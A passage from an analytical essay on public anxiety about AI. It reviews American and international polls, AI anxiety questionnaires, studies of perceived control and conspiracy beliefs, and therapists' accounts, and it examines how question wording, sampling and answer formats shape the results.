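The longest useful series comes from Pew, which asks people how they feel about AI's growing role in everyday life. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

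| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, became widely known. Concern has hardly changed in the three years since, although AI has improved enormously. This suggests that concern doesn't simply depend on how capable AI is.

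Overall concern has stayed flat, but among adults under 30 it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Young adults have become more concerned even though they are the most familiar with AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 62% of adults under 30 had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

The partisan gap in concern about AI has also reversed. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. By 2025 the parties were nearly level, with Republicans at 50% and Democrats at 51%, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In June 2026, the figures were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans.

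Polling on extinction shows the same shift. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Both groups had lived through the same advances in AI. Partisanship may explain a good part of the difference, since people often adopt their own side's view of an issue, and the Republican president, Donald Trump, opposes slowing AI down. But liberals and conservatives also get their news from different places, and may have heard different things about AI.

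The effect of the September warnings is harder to determine. The Quinnipiac University Poll also asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did. A two-point difference could easily result from chance variation between samples, so this measure shows no clear effect from the warnings.

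The warnings may still have persuaded some people, because they were about losing control of AI and the question is about daily life. A person could read them, decide that humanity was in serious danger, and still expect AI to be useful for recipes and tax returns in the meantime. To detect an effect, pollsters would have needed to ask the survival question in the same words before and after September.

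Questions about the pace of AI come closer to the subject of the warnings, and the evidence is mixed. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said the same in a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 16% in Pew's poll said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the other poll chose a side. Among people with an opinion, Pew's February figure was higher, at about 75%. Pew asked its panel again in mid-October, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people now worried that AI was moving too fast. Negative expectations had also risen sharply, especially among young adults, but these concerned the environment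 and schools, which were hardly the subjects of the September warnings.

Gallup (2026), surveying with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young people, whereas Pew's total was flat throughout. Pew asks about feelings, while Gallup asks about AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it. People can grow more comfortable with a company's chatbot without becoming more excited about AI.

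### One set of beliefs, many headlines

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples. In every one, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended heavily on whether respondents could choose a middle answer. Pew offers one, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac doesn't, and in March 34% of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm.

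Polls differ far more on questions about extinction. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The difference is 26 points, while the sampling error for polls of this size is normally two or three.

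It seems very unlikely that half of the believers changed their minds in seven months, because over roughly the same period Quinnipiac's respondents became more negative about AI and Pew's did not become less concerned. Differences between the polls are a more probable explanation. "Destroy humanity" can suggest the ruin of what makes people human, which many Americans already think AI is doing, whereas extinction means that everyone is dead. Registered voters also differ somewhat from adults in general.

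Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit respondents. YouGov uses a panel of volunteers, and Roser left all such opt-in panels out of his comparison because they can give badly biased results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Some people on opt-in panels click through the questions for the reward, and their careless "yes" answers make rare beliefs look more common than they are. To measure how much each of these causes contributes, a pollster would have to give each of the two wordings to a random half of one sample.

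Even if everyone answers carefully, a single set of beliefs can support very different headlines. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and they answer as follows:

- 10 people say 80%.
- 20 people say 50%.
- 30 people say 10%.
- 40 people say zero.

In this group, 10% think extinction is likely if "likely" means more than even odds, and 30% do if it means even odds or more. If the pollster asks who is at all concerned that AI could cause extinction, the 60% who gave a probability above zero may all say yes. The average probability is 21%, and the median, the answer of the person in the middle, is 10%. All of these figures are correct, so a campaigner or a sceptic can choose the one that suits their case.

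The 20 people who said 50% may not have been giving an estimate. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, who study how people judge risks, argued in 1999 that many people who say "fifty-fifty" mean only that they have no idea. If that is true of all 20, the average among the other respondents falls to about 14%. Their answers may also not indicate the kind of stress found in the snake experiment, where people were most stressed when they thought the odds were even. Those people had worked out the odds over hundreds of rounds, while someone who tells a pollster 50% because she has never thought about the question is probably not stressed by it.

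A poll respondent's stated probability of extinction is best read as a rough sign of how seriously that person takes the idea. Most people who answer a poll have never needed such a number before, and would not notice if they gave a different one a month later. Forecasters who publish a number, by contrast, have usually compared it with their other beliefs and expect to defend it.

### Believing in extinction and ranking other issues first

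The Argument also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

If 27% of voters think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI as a leading issue, only about 2% both think it likely and rank AI. That is about 7% of those who think extinction likely. Another 4% of voters ranked AI but do not think extinction likely, which is about 5% of the 73% who hold that view. The percentages are rounded, so both shares could be off by a few points. Still, thinking that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make a voter barely more likely to treat it as a leading issue. Most voters who ranked AI seem to have had some other reason, such as jobs.

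According to Jain's headline, these voters "don't care". They may instead have agreed to an alarming statement that they do not really believe and that has no connection with the rest of their lives. With only two issues to list, a parent who cannot pay the rent may put prices and health care first while caring a great deal about AI. Voters may also favor issues on which they think their vote could change something. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI, and a voter who expects nothing from either has little reason to choose between them on that issue. In that case, voters would rank AI low because they feel powerless, and they could be quite distressed about it.

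Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares it to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was already unpopular in polls, but the polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022. The poll offers some support for this explanation. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. Data centres that run AI are also visible to people passing by, and by October they had become prominent in major election races, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

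In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI salient. The poll cannot show whether this is true, and its 6% figure may be out of date because it predates the September warnings.

### Who feels in control

The most direct figures on perceived control come from Pew's June 2025 survey. Only 13% of Americans felt they had much control over the use of AI in their own lives, while 30% felt they had some and 57% felt they had little or none. 61% wanted more control, up from 55% a year earlier, and 17% were comfortable with the amount they had. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* reports that in June 2026, 53% felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their health care, and 63% wanted more say.

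Many of these people are right that they have little control over AI. Most Americans read AI summaries at the top of their search results, and few of them asked for the summaries. In the health-care survey, 46% were unsure whether AI had been used in their care, and it is hard to control something without knowing whether it is there. The feeling was more common among white adults (60%) than among Black, Asian or Hispanic adults (40 to 43%). If the question measured a general sense of helplessness in life, white adults would not be expected to score higher than Black and Hispanic adults, who are poorer on average. It may instead measure how much say people are used to having, or think they should have.

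These questions also concern AI as people encounter it now. A person who has switched off every AI feature on her phone may feel in control of AI in her own life but powerless over whether a company builds a superhuman machine. The polls provide mostly indirect evidence about that sense of powerlessness.

In a February 2026 Pew survey, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

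The 67% figure is the closest these polls come to measuring response efficacy. On that reading, two-thirds of Americans doubt the main remedy. But the question combines several doubts. One person may think that rules on AI cannot work because the technology moves too fast, which is low response efficacy in the strict sense. Another may think that good rules would work but that this government will never write them, and may just want a different government.

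The second kind of doubt seems common, because the answers changed with the party in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share without confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The change of president in January 2025 explains why the parties moved in opposite directions, which the difficulty of regulating AI does not. Confidence of this kind could recover after one election, at least among the winning party's supporters.

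Ortutay and Sanders also interviewed people who had taken part in the September poll, and their answers show that people who agree on the facts can respond to them differently. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expects self-driving trucks to take his job and mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, adding that it was going to evolve. Kelly Opp, in New Mexico, also thinks AI will keep progressing on its own once started, but the speed doesn't bother her. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI at work, is frustrated with both parties and says people need to try to do something. Reporters choose whom to quote, so three interviews cannot show how common each response is.

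In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, a majority of Americans expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. Nearly three-quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe. Expecting superhuman AI is different from believing that nothing could stop it, although the institute describes the public as seeing its development as inevitable. Respondents may only be predicting that governments will fail to stop it. To measure fatalism, a pollster would have to ask whether superhuman AI would arrive even if the major governments agreed to prevent it.

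### Slower, stopped or regulated

Whatever people think of their government, most want it to act on AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% of Americans consider guardrails for AI important, including 74% who consider them very important, and that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development down, while 9% were opposed. The second result is more informative because the question included a drawback, while the first asked only about "guardrails", which is an appealing word. But slower development is a drawback for AI companies, and support might be lower if the question mentioned higher prices or losing a lead to China.

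If the 86% and Pew's 67% both held in one group of people, at least 53% of them would support safety standards while doubting that the government can regulate AI effectively, since 86 and 67 add up to 53 more than 100. A large number of Americans, probably a majority, therefore want safety standards but do not expect effective regulation.

Witte's model predicts that such people will manage their fear if they see the threat as serious, while Bandura's scheme predicts that the self-confident ones will protest. The polls cannot show which prediction is right, because supporting a law in a poll takes no effort and is compatible with either response.

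How many people say they want to stop AI, and how many only want to slow it, depends on the options a poll offers. When the September Quinnipiac poll offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. The CBS poll likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Yet just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Many people who accept a pause when it is proposed evidently choose something milder when they can, so the Quinnipiac and CBS polls are a better guide to what people would ask for, and the Institute's survey is a better guide to what they would accept.

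Advocacy groups also commission many of these polls, and they choose which alternatives to test. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative presented, and the option of no regulation always lost. This result would be more reliable if a poll with someone else's list of alternatives confirmed it. Its general direction, however, matches the findings of pollsters with no stake in the outcome. In the Associated Press poll, about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

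Most Democrats and most Republicans want human control of AI, but Democrats are more likely to think AI is developing too fast. About three-quarters of them hold this view, compared with about half of Republicans.

### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked its question in 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. South Koreans are also used to advanced technology, so living with it does not automatically lead to high concern.

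The British public, like the American public, wants rules for AI. In a survey of about 3,500 people that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran in late 2024, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. This question is more useful than most for studying efficacy because respondents say whether the remedy would change how they feel. If their answers are accurate, a credible law could reduce unease in Britain before it prevented any harm, much as the unused button helped people in Glass and Singer's noise experiments.

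In parts of Asia, people are clearly more hopeful than fearful about AI. When the polling company Ipsos asked in 2024 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, 83% of respondents in China agreed, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos interviews people online, so in countries where many people are poor or live in the countryside, its respondents are more urban, educated and connected than the population. This probably exaggerates the difference between countries, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points.

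The Ipsos question, however, is about products, not machines that improve themselves. A shopkeeper in Jakarta who is delighted with her translation app would give the same answer whether she had never thought about people losing control of AI or had thought about it and been frightened.

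## Psychological questionnaires on AI anxiety

Pollsters usually ask one question about each worry. Psychologists who study AI anxiety ask people to respond to twenty or even sixty statements and add up the answers, so one careless reply matters less. They can also check whether people with high scores are anxious in general, lonely or suspicious. But most of the statements now in use have little to do with an abrupt transition, so the total scores have limited relevance to anxiety about one.

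### Twenty-one statements, two about losing control

The standard questionnaire is Wang and Wang's Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which appeared online in 2019 and in print as *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022). People rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 21 to 147. The scale has four parts:

| Part | Statements | Example |
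|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning to use AI products makes me anxious |
| Job replacement | 6 | I am afraid that AI will replace someone's job |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | I am afraid that someone may misuse AI |
| AI configuration | 3 | I find humanlike AI scary |

Only two statements, both in the sociotechnical blindness part, come close to describing the expected transition. One is about the fear that AI might get out of control and malfunction, and the other is about the fear that it might lead to autonomous robots. Wang and Wang started instead from the prospect that millions of people would have to change careers or learn new skills, and they first used the scale to predict how motivated people were to learn.

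This strongly affects the totals. Suppose a man is terrified of losing control of AI and gives a 7 to all four statements on sociotechnical blindness, but is at ease with everything else and answers 1. He scores 28 + 17 = 45, far below the German average of 69.6 that Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) report in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*. A woman who dreads learning new software, but has no other worry about AI, gives a 7 to the eight statements on learning and a 1 to the rest. She scores 56 + 13 = 69, almost exactly the average.

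The name "sociotechnical blindness" is also loaded. Hajek and colleagues explain it as fear that comes from a limited understanding of how much AI depends on humans. The name therefore implies that fear of losing control of AI is a misunderstanding, although experts disagree about whether it is.

The statements also differ in how much distress they imply. All of them express fear or unease, but a person can be afraid that AI will make people even lazier without being very distressed about it. *Born to Fear the Machine?*, a study of genetic and environmental influences on attitudes to AI, uses Wang and Wang's scale alongside one about robots. The robot scale has a similar statement about laziness, but its designers count it as a rational worry about society and score it separately from personal unease ("Robots scare me"). Wang and Wang's scale has no part for "anxiety about existential risks",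 which some researchers include in AI anxiety, according to *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a 2026 psychiatric review.

### Fear of the singularity

A few researchers have asked directly about more drastic change. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It measured fear of the singularity with statements such as "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality". The average was 3.38 on a five-point scale, a little above the neutral 3. The same people were mildly favourable to AI in general, averaging 4.79 on a scale where 4 is neutral.

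Because that statement is conditional, someone who thinks the singularity is a fairy tale could agree with it, just as most people would fear for their children if a war broke out tomorrow. The score therefore shows that people think a singularity would be bad, but it does not show that they are afraid now.

People who feared the singularity more tended to have less favourable attitudes to AI (a correlation of −0.30). Coelho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which greater fear went with more favourable attitudes. The model adjusts for people's other feelings about the singularity, which overlap heavily with fear, so it compares people who feel equally good about the singularity but differ in how much they fear it. That comparison is hard to interpret, so the plain correlation is safer to rely on.

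Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, gave 1,151 people 63 statements covering nine dimensions. Three statements concern a "cybernetic revolt", for example that AI may one day act against human control. These three averaged 3.03 out of 5, almost exactly neutral, though opinions varied widely. Uğur and Dursun call all nine dimensions AI-related anxiety, but two measure confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI. Willingness to learn had the highest average (4.03), so adding up all nine scores would make a confident, curious person look anxious.

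People mostly reject blunter statements. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans, and most disagreed with "I worry that AI will take over the world", as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. The answers date from June 2023, although the headline is in the present tense. About half the participants had just spent at least ten minutes with a chatbot, which may have affected their answers. This result is compatible with the national poll of the same year in which most voters accepted that AI could eventually threaten the human race.

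Other researchers ask people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, which measures belief rather than distress. In *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025), 862 engineering students rated how important it was to consider this probability, known as P(doom), but only 664 gave an estimate of their own. The estimates were sharply divided and had no significant relation to gender or department.

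### Feeling powerless because of AI

The most direct figures on powerlessness come from Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*. In the first of four studies, they asked 300 Americans how AI made them feel, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The averages were:

- 1.98 for powerlessness ("because of AI, do you feel powerless?")
- 1.99 for lack of control over important areas of life, such as work and family
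- 1.89 for threat to oneself
- 2.82 for threat to society

These numbers are low. Fewer than a quarter of the participants can have scored 5 or more on powerlessness, because a quarter answering 5 would have brought the average to 2.00 even if everyone else had answered 1.

Most Americans in Pew's 2025 survey, by contrast, felt they had little or no control over AI in their lives. The samples differ, and so do the questions. People also have no control over the weather or interest rates, but few would say they feel powerless because of it. Unlike the helpless reader, many of Pew's respondents may have noticed their lack of control without being distressed by it.

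Participants saw a greater threat to society than to themselves, which fits Pew's finding that Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. But the wording may have widened the gap. One statement about the self uses the words "I am often scared", while one about society uses only "I worry", which is easier to agree with.

It helps to put the averages from these studies on a common scale, where 0 is the lowest possible answer and 100 the highest:

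| What people rated | Study | Average, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to oneself because of AI | Zhao and colleagues | 15 |
| Feeling powerless because of AI | Zhao and colleagues | 16 |
| Threat to society because of AI | Zhao and colleagues | 30 |
| AI anxiety on Wang and Wang's scale | Hajek and colleagues | 39 |
| AI revolt against humans | Uğur and Dursun | 51 |
| Fear of the singularity | Coelho and colleagues | 60 |

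Average scores rise as the questions shift from how a person feels now to what might happen to everybody. Part of this rise comes from the answer format. An undecided person picks the middle of an agree–disagree scale and scores 50, while a person who feels no anxiety picks "not at all" on a scale of intensity and scores 0. The populations surveyed also differ. A high score for fear of the singularity is not good evidence that many people feel threatened or powerless in their own lives.

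### A survey in which 96% feared death

*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia through social media and seems to show far more distress. It reports that 96% feared death, 93% feared condemnation and 92.7% were anxious about meaninglessness, and concludes that people are widely apprehensive about humanity's future in an era of AI.

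The study used an existing questionnaire of 13 yes-or-no statements about death, fate, guilt and the meaning of life, none of which mentions AI. It added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement. People therefore had to respond to statements such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety" with AI as the stated context, even if AI had never made them think about death. The 96% also seems to include anyone who gave an anxious answer to either of two statements about death.

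The study's own figures show that AI cannot explain the result. Of the 300 participants, 143 said they did not know of recent AI such as ChatGPT. All but 12 participants counted as fearing death, so at least 131 of those 143 did, and a development they had not heard of is unlikely to be the reason.

The answers themselves may also be unreliable. According to the published table, 82% answered "no" to "I know life has meaning". It seems more likely that many people misread the English statements, or that something went wrong in recording the answers, than that four-fifths of respondents saw no meaning in life.

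The sample has problems too. Alkhalifah and colleagues used a convenience sample of people who answered a form on social media. Half the participants were in their twenties, and about half worked or studied in health, science or engineering. People with strong feelings about a subject are also more likely to fill in a form about it. A random sample would have fixed these problems, but not the wording of the statements. To find out how much AI adds to people's fear of death, the researchers could have given a random half of the participants the same statements without the opening words about AI.

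### Who is more anxious

Views of AI seem to vary somewhat with personality. In Guingrich and Graziano's survey, people who were lonelier or more neurotic (more prone to negative emotions) had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Those who were more agreeable, more socially confident or more familiar with technology had more favourable ones. Hajek and colleagues surveyed 3,270 adults in Germany, selected to match the population by age, sex and region. AI anxiety correlated with symptoms of general anxiety (0.34) and depression (0.32). The AI anxiety and general anxiety scores therefore have about 12% of their variation in common (0.34² ≈ 0.12), so this AI anxiety scale measures more than general anxiety.

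Women are often more anxious about AI than men, but the differences are mostly small. Women scored higher in Germany. They also feared the singularity more in Coelho and colleagues' study, where a randomly chosen woman would be more fearful than a randomly chosen man about 64% of the time. In Uğur and Dursun's survey, women were somewhat more suspicious that others use AI for surveillance and control, while men were more uneasy about interacting with it.

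Findings on age are inconsistent. Older and retired Germans had the highest AI anxiety, but Uğur and Dursun found no difference between age groups. In Pew's 2026 survey, adults under 30 were more concerned about AI than those aged 30 to 64. Retired people don't have jobs to lose to AI, so their high scores may come from the questionnaire's many statements about learning. A young graduate may find AI easy to use but still worry about what it will do to her career.

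Using AI does not reliably make people less anxious about it either. AI users in Uğur and Dursun's survey were slightly more anxious about AI than non-users (3.82 versus 3.60 out of 5). But Liang and Du (2026), *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat*, found that Chinese students who had better experiences with AI tools saw AI as less of a threat to their careers. The quality of people's experience with AI may matter more than whether they use it.

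### Suspicion of AI and its owners

Zhao and colleagues mainly studied conspiracy beliefs. They gave people ten statements, half accusing powerful humans of using AI for evil ends and half accusing AI itself. People who agreed with one half usually agreed with the other (a correlation of 0.78), so the researchers combined them. Agreeing with a statement doesn't always mean someone is gullible. Many well-informed people would accept the statement that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly. Someone who takes warnings about an AI takeover seriously might also agree with some of the statements about AI without believing in any secret plot.

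In the survey of 300 people, those who thought AI could operate without human help tended to believe more in conspiracies (a correlation of 0.32), and those who thought AI's interests matched people's tended to believe in them less (−0.19). There was no clear link between belief in conspiracies and how intelligent people thought AI was.

Zhao and colleagues then ran three experiments with invented products. Some participants read about an AI that needs instructions or information from its users, others about one that acts without them. The AI served either its users or the company behind it. The table gives average conspiracy beliefs about the product on a scale from 1 to 7:

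| Product and participants | Needs user input | Acts without it | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, 400 Americans | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Banking chatbot, 400 Americans | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping app, 400 Americans and 397 Chinese | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Participants were randomly assigned to the descriptions, so the descriptions must have caused these differences. The effects are modest but appeared in every experiment. News that AI systems increasingly act on their own might make people more suspicious in the same way, though a pushy shopping app is very different from self-improving AI.

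The researchers also asked what connects the descriptions to the beliefs. An autonomous AI might seem more threatening to society, and this might make a conspiracy more believable. When they pooled their data, perceived threat to society did account for part of both effects. The individual experiments were less consistent: it helped to explain the effect of autonomy but not of shared interests for the first shopping app, and the reverse for the banking chatbot. (The pooled results for autonomy and shared interests also have the wrong signs, probably because someone swapped the labels.)

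Powerlessness did not explain the effect on conspiracy beliefs in the survey of 300 people, and the experiments did not measure powerlessness. Survey respondents who felt more powerless did believe more in conspiracies (a correlation of 0.53), but they usually also saw a greater threat to society. Once the researchers accounted for that perceived threat, powerlessness no longer reliably predicted conspiracy beliefs. Lack of control contributed only slightly, and only to the effect of autonomy. This fits the laboratory work, in which lowering people's sense of control had almost no effect on conspiracy beliefs.

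### Does a weak sense of control cause AI anxiety?

*AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* found that teachers with more confidence in their ability to use AI had much less AI anxiety (a correlation of −0.59). This does not establish that people are anxious about AI because they lack control, or that giving them control would calm them.

One problem is that the teachers rated their confidence with AI tools, which is a kind of self-efficacy. *Multidimensional perceived school support and AI learning anxiety among university students* notes that self-efficacy is not identical to a judgment of control, although it treats confidence in learning about AI as an expression of that judgment. Someone can have high self-efficacy and still feel powerless, like the helpless reader. Some of the correlation is also built into the questions. "I am confident that I can use AI" and "learning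 to use AI makes me anxious" are nearly opposites, so people who agree with one will tend to disagree with the other, whether or not either feeling causes the other.

A correlation between anxiety and self-efficacy also does not show which came first. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* models anxiety as lowering self-efficacy, with a coefficient of −0.48, while *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* models self-efficacy as lowering anxiety. Both are plausible. An anxious student may avoid AI tools and never gain confidence, and a student without confidence may become anxious when a course requires them. The correlation between the two scores is the same whichever one a researcher treats as the cause, so a single round of questionnaires cannot distinguish between the two models.

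Liang and Du's study of 548 Chinese students comes closer to measuring control, with statements such as that many AI-related changes affecting the student's career are beyond her control. In their model, AI anxiety lowers perceived control and low control then increases the perceived threat from AI, by which they mean mainly a threat to the student's career. The effect that runs through control is the product of the two steps:

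*(−0.145) × (−0.135) ≈ 0.02*

The total effect of AI anxiety on perceived threat was 0.147, and only about 13% of it ran through perceived control. Students' expectation that their efforts would pay off, which is close to response efficacy, was much more strongly related to perceived threat (0.341). A model with this expectation but without perceived control explained 41.9% of the differences in perceived threat, and adding perceived control raised this to 42.9%. Liang and Du conclude that perceived control reduces perceived threat, but they acknowledge that they cannot strictly infer causes because they questioned everyone only once.

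General anxiety could also produce both low control and AI anxiety. In Germany, it had a correlation of 0.34 with AI anxiety. If it also had a correlation of −0.5 with perceived control, then control and AI anxiety would have a correlation of 0.34 × (−0.5) = −0.17, even if neither affected the other. That is enough to account for the weak link between AI anxiety and control in Liang and Du's model, but not for the teachers' correlation of −0.59, since even a perfect correlation between general anxiety and low confidence would give only −0.34. Much of the rest must come from the overlap in the questions or a real effect in either direction.

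More sophisticated statistics do not remove the difficulty of telling cause from effect. *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* applies Bayesian network analysis to data from 1,610 students. This kind of method can suggest the direction of an effect from correlations, but researchers usually have to assume that they have measured every important common cause.

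An experiment could settle the question. Researchers would give all participants the same warning about AI. A random half would then read accurate information about a decision that people like them can influence, with evidence that others are taking part, while the other half would read a text of the same length unrelated to control. The researchers would have to check that the information raised perceived control without changing perceived danger. The writing task in the replication on belief in God failed to change perceived control. They would then measure AI anxiety over several weeks, using statements about the transition rather than about learning software. With about 400 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation.

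Researchers could test the opposite direction by offering a random half of a group of anxious people an effective treatment for general anxiety and seeing whether that half came to feel more in control of what happens with AI. If both experiments worked, they would show that a low sense of control and anxiety each worsen the other. Surveying the same people every month would be a cheaper start, and would show whether a person's sense of control usually falls before her anxiety rises. But an event such as the warnings of September 2026 could change both at once, and a monthly survey could not distinguish that from one causing the other.

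## Reports from therapists and from people close to AI

Therapists, anthropologists and people who write about their own fears can describe details that questionnaire scores leave out, such as what the nights are like for someone who feels helpless about AI, and what would help. Their reports are good evidence that a reaction exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because the people in them are not a random sample. Clients see a therapist because they are suffering, and forum members post because they have something to say.

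### In the consulting room

*AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) brings together accounts from two therapists. Candice Thompson, who works in Silicon Valley, said in autumn 2026 that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients outside the technology industry. She said she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Mark Wilkes wrote of "techistential dread", the disorientation of not knowing whether the next advance will help people or harm them.

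Silicon Valley is not a typical place to practise therapy, and reporters writing about AI anxiety look for therapists who have noticed it, so therapists whose clients talk about other things go unquoted. More talk about AI doesn't necessarily mean more distress, since an anxious client who talked about the pandemic in 2020 may talk about AI now. To tell the difference, a clinic would have to track how many people come and how ill they are, as well as what they talk about.

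Polls by mental health organisations cover more people in less depth. The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events, Personal Finances* (2026) reports that 53% of 2,201 adults polled in April 2026 said they were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI, up from 44% a year earlier. The rise is too large to be sampling error. But 62% were anxious about paying their bills and 71% about the economy, and nearly half said they were more anxious in general than the year before. Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026), from a company that sells therapy, put the share of Americans anxious about AI at only one in four. These figures are too far apart for either to be a good estimate of how many people need help.

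### A reasonable worry or a disorder

The Korean psychiatrist So Hye Jo, in the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, sorts such anxiety into five categories:

- anxiety about competence, such as failing to keep up with new tools
- anxiety about losing a job, and with it a role in life
- distrust of systems that watch people or make decisions nobody can explain
- unease about machines that seem to have minds or feelings
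- existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future, including human survival

Jo considers AI a source of stress that can bring on or worsen anxiety, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, especially in people who are already vulnerable.

Clinicians usually ask whether a worry is out of proportion. The standard criteria for generalised anxiety disorder require excessive worry on most days for at least six months, which the person finds hard to control and which causes real distress or gets in the way of life. Judging proportion works well for a fear of lifts, because everyone knows roughly how dangerous lifts are, but badly for the last of Jo's categories, because forecasters disagree widely about the danger. A psychiatrist has no special knowledge that would let her tell a patient that believing in a 10% chance of catastrophe is sensible but believing in a 60% chance is a symptom.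 Jo asks clinicians to judge whether the fear exceeds the actual threat, but offers no way to measure the threat.

Most of the signs on her list don't depend on the odds. A clinician can ask whether the patient sleeps, has had trouble at work, avoids people, repeatedly searches for AI news to calm down, or has thought of suicide. The clinician can also check whether the patient is still in touch with reality. A patient who thinks AI may escape human control by 2035, and who would relax if progress stalled, has a belief that some experts share. But a patient needs urgent help if he is certain that the chatbot on his phone has singled him out and takes every denial as proof.

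Neither the campaigner nor the calm fatalist has a disorder by these signs. The helpless reader, who is up late every night and can't concentrate in class, would benefit from treatment even if her forecast is right. Doctors treat depression in people with cancer without denying that they have cancer.

### Treatment that leaves the forecast alone

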